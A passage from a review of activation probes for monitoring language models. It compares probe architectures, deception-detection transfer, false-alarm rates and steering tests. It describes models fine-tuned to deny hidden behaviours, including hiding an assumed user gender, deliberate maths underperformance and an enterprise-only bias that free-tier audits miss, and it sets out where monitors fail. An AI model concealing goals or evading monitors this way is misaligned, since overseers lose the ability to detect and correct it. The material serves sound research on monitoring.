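s = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x)

where x₁ to xₙ are the training activations. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm fits the α values by penalised least squares, then measures how steeply the score changes in each direction around the training examples. It rebuilds M from these gradients, so that directions with a strong effect on the score count for more in the distance, and repeats the process for several rounds.

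The size of such a probe depends on its training set. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 entries per activation, it has 1,000 α values and 8.4 million distinct numbers in M, and it must also store the 4.1 million numbers in the training activations. Fitting it exactly involves a table of similarities between all pairs of examples. For the 152,980 training transcripts in FIBS, this table would take up about 94 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so the method suits small datasets better.

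The 2025 method combines layers by extracting a few directions from each layer, projecting the activation onto each one, and training a final predictor on the results. With 32 layers and two directions per layer, the final predictor has only 64 inputs. Linear or logistic regression can replace the kernel machine at each step. Testing this version too is useful because otherwise a gain from combining layers could be mistaken for a gain from the kernel.

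*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses a recursive feature machine as a nonlinear probe for motivated reasoning and fits a separate one for each class.

### Covariance and axial probes

Averaging activations over tokens lets a probe cover more of the text but loses information. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) notes that the average discards how the activations vary around it. Suppose one text has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so a mean-pooled probe gives them the same score. The covariance of the two entries is 1 in the first text and −1 in the second, so a probe that uses covariances can separate them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes covariance pooling alongside mean and attention pooling for this reason.

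Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted their covariance probe from an unpublished implementation by the interpretability company Goodfire. At each token, it joins the activations from six layers into one long vector and projects that to 64 numbers, gₜ. It then computes

C = average over tokens of (gₜ − ḡ)(gₜ − ḡ)ᵀ

where ḡ is the average of gₜ. After smoothing C and taking its matrix square root S, the probe computes 256 features of the form aᵀSb, with learned vectors a and b. A linear classifier combines these with 64 averages from a separate projection. The whole probe has 768d + 33,153 parameters. Shuffling the activations wouldn't change its score, so it can use word order only as far as the activations themselves reflect it.

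The axial probe is a small transformer. It reduces each activation to 256 numbers and passes them through four blocks. Each block applies attention across tokens, then across the six layers, and the probe computes its score from the final token. Splitting attention this way saves computation. For 500 tokens and six layers, a block compares about 1.5 million pairs of positions, instead of the 9 million it would compare if every position attended to every other. The probe has 256d + 6,299,393 parameters, where d is the length of each activation vector.

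### Four probes on the same data

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the covariance and axial probes with averaged linear probes and averaged multilayer probes. The averaged probes read one token near the end of the conversation at the same six layers, while the covariance and axial probes read every token of the final question and reply. The table gives the results for Kimi K3, whose activations have 7,168 entries each. The held-out conversations come from FIBS, and the outside test uses labelled agent transcripts.

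| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters | AUROC, held-out conversations | AUROC, agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over layers | One | 43,014 | 0.923 | 0.89 |
| Multilayer, averaged over layers | One | 11,013,126 | 0.917 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Many | 5,538,177 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Axial | Many | 8,134,401 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

(For the averaged probes, the held-out figure is the mean AUROC of the six single-layer probes. Averaging their scores might do better.)

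On every larger model except Kimi K3, all four probes scored within 0.05 of each other on the agent transcripts. This is a smaller difference than one would expect from the held-out scores. On Qwen3.5-397B, for instance, the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925 on held-out conversations, against 0.998 for the axial probe, but most of that advantage disappeared on new data.

The gap on Kimi K3 seems real. On a second collection of agent transcripts, the covariance and axial probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on that model and the multilayer and linear probes scored 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the wording of the final question. At a strict cut-off that flags 1% of harmless steps, the covariance probe caught the most harmful steps on five of nine models, the axial probe on two, and the multilayer and linear probes on one each.

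The reason the larger probes did better on Kimi K3 is less clear. The multilayer probe reads the same activations as the linear one, so its gain from 0.89 to 0.94 comes from capacity. The covariance and axial probes differ from the linear probe in both the span they read and the function they compute. These two effects can't be separated because the comparison has no linear probe that reads many tokens. The multilayer probe was also at a disadvantage because its training settings came from a search on another model. With the best settings for Kimi K3, its held-out AUROC was 0.946 instead of 0.917.

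The linear probe may also be undertrained. In the search on Qwen3.5-397B, its loss kept falling as the learning rate increased, up to the highest rate tried. The final probes also used a single seed, so it is unclear how much of a 0.04 difference another seed would remove.

### Seeds and baselines in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues trained each of their cyberattack probes with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. The table shows the weighted test error for four of these probes. The last three are nonlinear.

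| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The linear probe's results hardly vary between seeds, as expected for a convex problem. MultiMax varies so much that its median seed is worse than the linear probe and its chosen seed is better, so either probe could have scored higher in an experiment with one seed. The rolling-window probe's lead of 3.7 points over the linear probe is much larger than the variation between the rolling-window probe's seeds.

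Much of that lead comes from how the probes pool long prompts, but the larger probe also did better on short prompts, where dilution is less of a problem. On those prompts, the attention probe missed 10.0% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts, while the linear probe missed 13.7% and flagged 1.05%.

Kramár and colleagues also ran their probes on 12 of the public datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used. Their attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975 and their linear probe only 0.814, but the earlier paper's logistic regression, which is also linear, had reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's lower score to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Pooling may also have contributed, because their linear probe averages over tokens and the earlier one reads the last token. They conclude that the choice of architecture matters about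 ten times as much as the choice of seed. But the attention probe's lead over the earlier logistic regression is only 0.031, about three times the 0.011 gained from picking the best seed.

On the dataset for judging whether an action is morally acceptable, logistic regression on the last token scored 0.83, an attention probe without a neural network scored 0.86, and the Gemini team's attention probe with one scored 0.94. Adding a neural network seems to help more on this task than reading more tokens, although the two attention probes come from different papers and some of the difference between them may be due to training.

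### Sparse autoencoder features as inputs

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few active features out of a very large set, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept people can name. A linear probe on these features is a nonlinear probe on the activation, and a very large one. The smallest autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used on Gemma-2-9B have about 117 million weights, though training them requires no labels.

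If an autoencoder's features match real concepts, a probe could pick out the right ones from very few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by selecting the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes and fitting a logistic regression to them. They then tested whether adding these probes to the available methods improves results when the method for each dataset is chosen by validation performance. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them didn't help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Randomly flipped labels make validation data unreliable, so for that case they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

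The autoencoder probes also often did worse than logistic regression on altered test data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase.

An earlier report found a small advantage for autoencoder probes that take each feature's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a similar advantage on 60 datasets. Pooling raised the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still read only the last token. When the competing probes used attention pooling, the share fell to 8.7%. Most of the autoencoder probes' apparent gain therefore came from reading more tokens. A positive result by Gallifant and colleagues has the same problem, because they compared multi-token autoencoder probes with single-token baselines.

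Autoencoder features can still help with checking a dataset. One feature separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, yet was active mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, which gave probes a shortcut. They later found the same shortcut by running an ordinary logistic regression over other text and looking at where it scored highest.

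Later results also indicate that current autoencoders lose information. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression detected the features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Each true feature in this test is a direction, which suits linear probes but should suit autoencoders too.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and autoencoders both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Even an autoencoder trained with the true features can't reconstruct the missing combination. Sparse coding can reconstruct it because it searches for the best set of active features separately for each activation instead of computing them in one pass. This would take more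 computation per token, which is a drawback for monitoring.

### Deciding whether to enlarge a probe

1. Start with a well-fitted linear probe. Tune the penalty, run the training until the loss stops falling, and try several layers and pooling rules. If you wrote the training code yourself, compare it with a standard logistic regression on the same activations.

2. Find out where the linear probe fails. If it does well on held-out texts from the training source and badly on outside data, suspect the training texts first. If it does badly on both, it may lack capacity or span.

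3. Enlarge one thing at a time. To widen the span, keep the probe linear and let it read more tokens or concatenated layers. To add capacity, keep the input fixed and add a second-degree term or a small hidden layer. Try a covariance or axial probe only after that, and tune each probe separately on the model it will read.

4. Train every nonlinear probe with at least five seeds and score them all on out-of-distribution data. Suppose the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.900 and five multilayer probes average 0.915, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds. The standard error of that average is 0.0045, so the average gain is probably not due to the seeds. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 7% of seeds would still do worse than the linear probe.

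5. Keep the larger probe only if its gain exceeds the variation between seeds and also holds up when you resample the test texts. Choose the seed to deploy on validation data, then measure that one probe on texts that played no part in any of these choices.

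## Testing a probe on new data and on the model's behaviour

A probe that does well on its own dataset can still fail in use, because real traffic contains kinds of text missing from the dataset and a far smaller share of positives than a test set. Anyone building a monitor needs to measure the effects of both. Showing that the model itself uses the probe's direction requires a separate kind of test.

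### From one kind of deception to another

Deception is a useful concept for testing transfer because people have already sorted it into kinds. Natarajan and colleagues took 16 kinds, such as bluff, evasion, concealment and forgery, from a published taxonomy and had a language model write an honest and a dishonest system prompt for each. They trained probes on these prompt pairs and scored them on ten datasets of Gemma 2 9B's replies. The table gives AUROCs for the default probe, whose prompts mention only an honest or a deceptive person, and for the best taxonomy probe on each dataset.

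| Dataset | Default probe | Best taxonomy probe |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model must convince someone of a lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best all-round probe gained only 0.032 over the default, while picking a probe for each dataset gained 0.108. The team picked the all-round probe on 150 validation replies but picked the probe for each dataset after seeing the test scores, so some of the larger gain is luck, though probably not most of it. When they picked a probe on a random half of a dataset, it also came first of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

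Picking a probe this way requires labelled examples of the right kind of deception. To test whether knowing the kind is enough to pick a probe, the team generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the default on 12 sets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. Like the training prompts, the prompts used to generate these sets told the model to deceive in the named way, so real cases are likely to be harder. It still makes sense to write prompts for the kind of deception one is most worried about. For sandbagging, the prompts about concealment worked best.

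*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports more encouraging results for universal probes. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, logic or facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to the others. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, and did no better when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a single direction can work for all of them. But because its training included every kind in the test, this result doesn't show that the probe would catch a new kind of lie. Testing that requires leaving one kind out of training entirely.

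### Models trained to hide a belief

Safety researchers worry most about lies from a model that has acquired a goal in training and conceals it. No one has a collection of such lies, so Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained models to produce them. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model edit the answers for consistency. Then they removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the questions and edited answers. They did this for seven behaviours on each of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, and 13 of the 14 resulting models were usable. The other did not lie consistently.

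One of these models assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does and should deny it, then answers that it has no information. The control questions are about things the model has no information on, such as the user's age or hair colour.

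The table shows the drop mentioned earlier, from ordinary prompted lies to these trained ones, for each of the three detectors. The figures are medians. None of the detectors reads the model's reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts after honest and deceptive system prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
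| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the team had kept only lies that the reasoning reveals.

All the detectors got better at detecting prompted lies as models became more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. It's unknown whether the same holds for trained lies, which the team tested at only one model size.

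Part of the drop comes from the cut-off. The team set it so that each detector would flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and it may not suit interrogations. The facts probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it scores a positive example above a negative one about three times in four. If the scores for each class followed normal distributions with equal spread, the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The fall in AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75 is still serious.

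The team also gave the gender prompts directly to a model that had not been fine-tuned. The facts probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did badly again, so they seem to fail to detect this kind of lie however it arises. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy on the fine-tuned models.

### A better result on some of the same models

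Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their FIBS probes on seven of these models, one for each behaviour, and on an eighth that they trained themselves. Their axial probe, the small transformer, had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths.

The gap between this result and the earlier one is smaller than it looks, because balanced accuracy at a cut-off set elsewhere is a stricter measure than AUROC. The median AUROC rose from 0.75 for the better of the earlier detectors to 0.908, which is a real improvement, though the set of models was partly different.

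The FIBS probes differed from the earlier ones in several ways. They were trained on about 153,000 varied transcripts, while the earlier probes were trained on simple facts and questions about cities. They also read more of the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored each denial differently too. They appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?", computed the probe score with the answer "Yes." and again with "No.", and subtracted one score from the other. If a conversation about medicine raises both scores by 2, the subtraction cancels the increase.

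The question and the subtraction may explain more of the gain than the probe does. The team's simplest baseline uses no probe and just appends the same question and compares how likely the model is to answer "No" and "Yes". Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's. Cooney and colleagues had also asked a follow-up question, but they read the activation at whichever answer the model gave and didn't compare the two answers. Scoring their old probe with the subtraction would be an easy way to settle this.

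The two teams also disagree about the maths model. Cooney and colleagues reported that their maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems, including some disguised as puzzles, and took this as evidence of a belief that extends beyond the training questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal of underperforming when someone just asks about it, so a denial may be sincere and the probe may be right not to flag it. In support, they report that the probe's AUROC rises from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contains an example of the model underperforming.

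Both could be right, since a model can be disposed to fail at maths problems without knowing this in every conversation. But the rise to 0.93 is weak evidence that the model lacked the belief earlier. Once the example is included, the denial contradicts something in the conversation. The probes were trained on this type of falsehood, so they would do better on it whether or not the model had believed anything before. Also, if a missing belief can always explain a low score, no result on such models could count against the probe.

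The eighth model steers customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt says the user is on the enterprise tier. At a cut-off that flags 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise users and 2% of the same denials to free users, so someone auditing the model through a free account would find nothing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* similarly reports that the directions for traits such as assertiveness change with the character the model is playing.

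Hollinsworth and colleagues ran another test in which the model's belief is easier to establish. They kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint from an answer key that made it switch. In Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe almost perfectly separated switched answers from unswitched ones. However, if the model treats the answer key as reliable, the hint may have changed its belief. The follow-up question also asked whether the answer would have been the same without the key, so the probe may detect the key's influence rather than a contradiction with what the model believes.

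### False alarms when positives are rare

Suppose a probe catches 90% of positives and flags 1% of negatives, and 100 texts in a million are positive.

| | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 100 | 90 |
| Concept absent | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or one in 112. In general, with π as the share of positives, r as the recall and f as the false-positive rate,

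share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, f would have to fall to 0.009%, or one negative in 11,000, which few probes could achieve. If the scores are normal with equal spread in both classes, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 catches 72% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 20% at 0.009%. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, a tester would need to run the probe on about 33,000 harmless texts without any false alarms.

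Having a language model review the flagged texts can remove most of the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 81 true flags and about 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the probe and the language model make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a language model will often also flag the harmless texts that a probe wrongly flags.

False positives matter more with agents because a monitor scores every step. At a 1% false-positive rate per step, a 50-step task in which the agent behaves honestly would trigger at least one alarm 39% of the time if the errors were independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the cut-offs for their agent tests using the test steps themselves, so the 1% rate is guaranteed on those steps but could be higher on a new task. On the long tasks of a second benchmark, BashArena, the general question about unrequested actions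 produced false alarms, so they replaced it with a question about a hidden side task. They say false positives are likely to be a problem in real deployments.

The cut-off is also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off. With a corrected cut-off, the probe caught 73.2%.

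An overall rate also doesn't show which harmless texts the probe flags. Natarajan and colleagues describe a prompt that casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because honesty was out of character, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies did not flag it. A monitor with this flaw would raise alarms when a model resists pressure to lie.

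### Removing a direction and adding it

None of these tests shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. For that, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a direction, as in Henry's experiments, by setting the activation's component along it to zero. Steering pushes the activation along the direction:

h′ = h + a|h|u

where u has length 1 and a sets the strength. With h = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and a = 0.1, the length of h is 5 and the result is (3.5, 4).

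A hard enough push in any direction will change a model's answers, so the size of the change means little without a comparison. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at an equal side effect, which they measure as the change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p before steering and q and 1 − q after, it is

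p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A shift from 50% to 60% gives 0.02, and no shift gives 0.

Researchers also test a random direction that produces the same amount of side effect. In one experiment, they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards "unknown" on trivia questions that it had got wrong and answered inconsistently. The share of these questions it declined to answer rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 7 points for the random direction. Most of the effect therefore came from the specific direction rather than from disturbing the activations.

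### The best detector and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker also steered with the family of directions they had tested as probes. Detection was best near λ = τ, but for truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, steering worked best closer to the difference of means, with λ between 10 and 316 times τ. For truthfulness, steering along the λ = τ direction had 21–64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means when the side effects were equal.

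The gap in steering was much smaller for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. A direction between the two had 27–56% more effect, but much of that gain disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering, so the gain may come from the choice of texts.

In a sweep over layers, 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept agreed with the main result. The test was lenient because it allowed ties. A combination passed if the near-best steering directions lay at or beyond the near-best probing directions.

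The earlier example, with ambition at (3, 0), French at (1, 2) and a probe (2, −1) that ignores French, shows why the roles differ. The probe can be written as

(2, −1) = 0.83 × (3, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 2)

so steering along the probe adds ambition and also removes some French. The term that cancels a nuisance in detection causes an unwanted change in steering. The difference of means, (3, 0), adds ambition alone.

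Bajwa and Poesio found the same split for two of their three concepts. On outside data, logistic regression with mean pooling detected deception and high stakes best, and the difference of means steered best. To measure steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. Let D be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The effect is

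(D after steering − D before) / (D for transcripts with the behaviour − D before)

If pushing the activations raises D from −0.6 to −0.2, and D is 0.2 for real examples of the behaviour, the effect is 0.5, because D has risen halfway to its value for real examples. On real conversations, pushing activations by twice the gap between the classes gave an effect for the high-stakes concept of 1.34 with the difference-of-means direction and 0.32 with the logistic regression direction.

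For sycophancy, the ranking reversed. The difference of means at the last token detected it best, and the direction from the attention probe steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the data caused the reversal, because sycophantic replies are set apart by their final word, which mean pooling dilutes. They steered only with mean-pooled and attention-pooled directions, so the steering comparison didn't include the best detector.

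The reversal also depends on how one measures steering. Bajwa and Poesio had a language model rate the steered model's replies. A push of one class gap along the difference of means raised the sycophancy rating on arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, although the replies became much less coherent. No other direction or strength raised the rating nearly as much, so by this measure the difference of means steered sycophancy best. At the same setting, however, the model's own yes-or-no judgment moved the wrong way, with an effect of −0.92.

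For deception and high stakes, steering changed the model's judgment of a transcript but barely changed the text it generated on outside data. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* likewise found that the directions that change a model's self-reported appetite for risk are largely separate from those that change the risks it takes. A causal claim therefore has to specify which behaviour changed.

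### Answers that bypass the truth direction

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked four models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41–89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, up from 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true". These two changes alone don't show that the persona changes the answer by changing what the model represents as true.

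Ghosh tested that account by removing the truth directions, which reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%. If the persona had raised agreement from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would leave agreement at 57%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism.

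A probe can detect a concept accurately even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. Suppose an ambitious text raises two entries of an activation by 2, and later layers use only the second. A probe on the first entry works perfectly, but removing that entry doesn't change the output. Similarly, the persona could affect the truth probe's reading and the model's answer through separate mechanisms.

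A model may still use the information a probe finds when ablating the probe's direction leaves the output unchanged. For example, if two entries of the activation held the same information and later layers took the larger one, removing either alone would not affect the output. Models may store truth in several such copies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* extracted five perpendicular directions one after another, and each still separated true from false statements across kinds of truth. Steering along the paper's most general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened it.

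A probe can still work as a monitor if the model doesn't use the probe's direction, as long as the readings correlate with the behaviour. However, fine-tuning could break that correlation without making the model worse at its task, because the output doesn't depend on the direction. It would therefore be wise to test the probe again after every model update.
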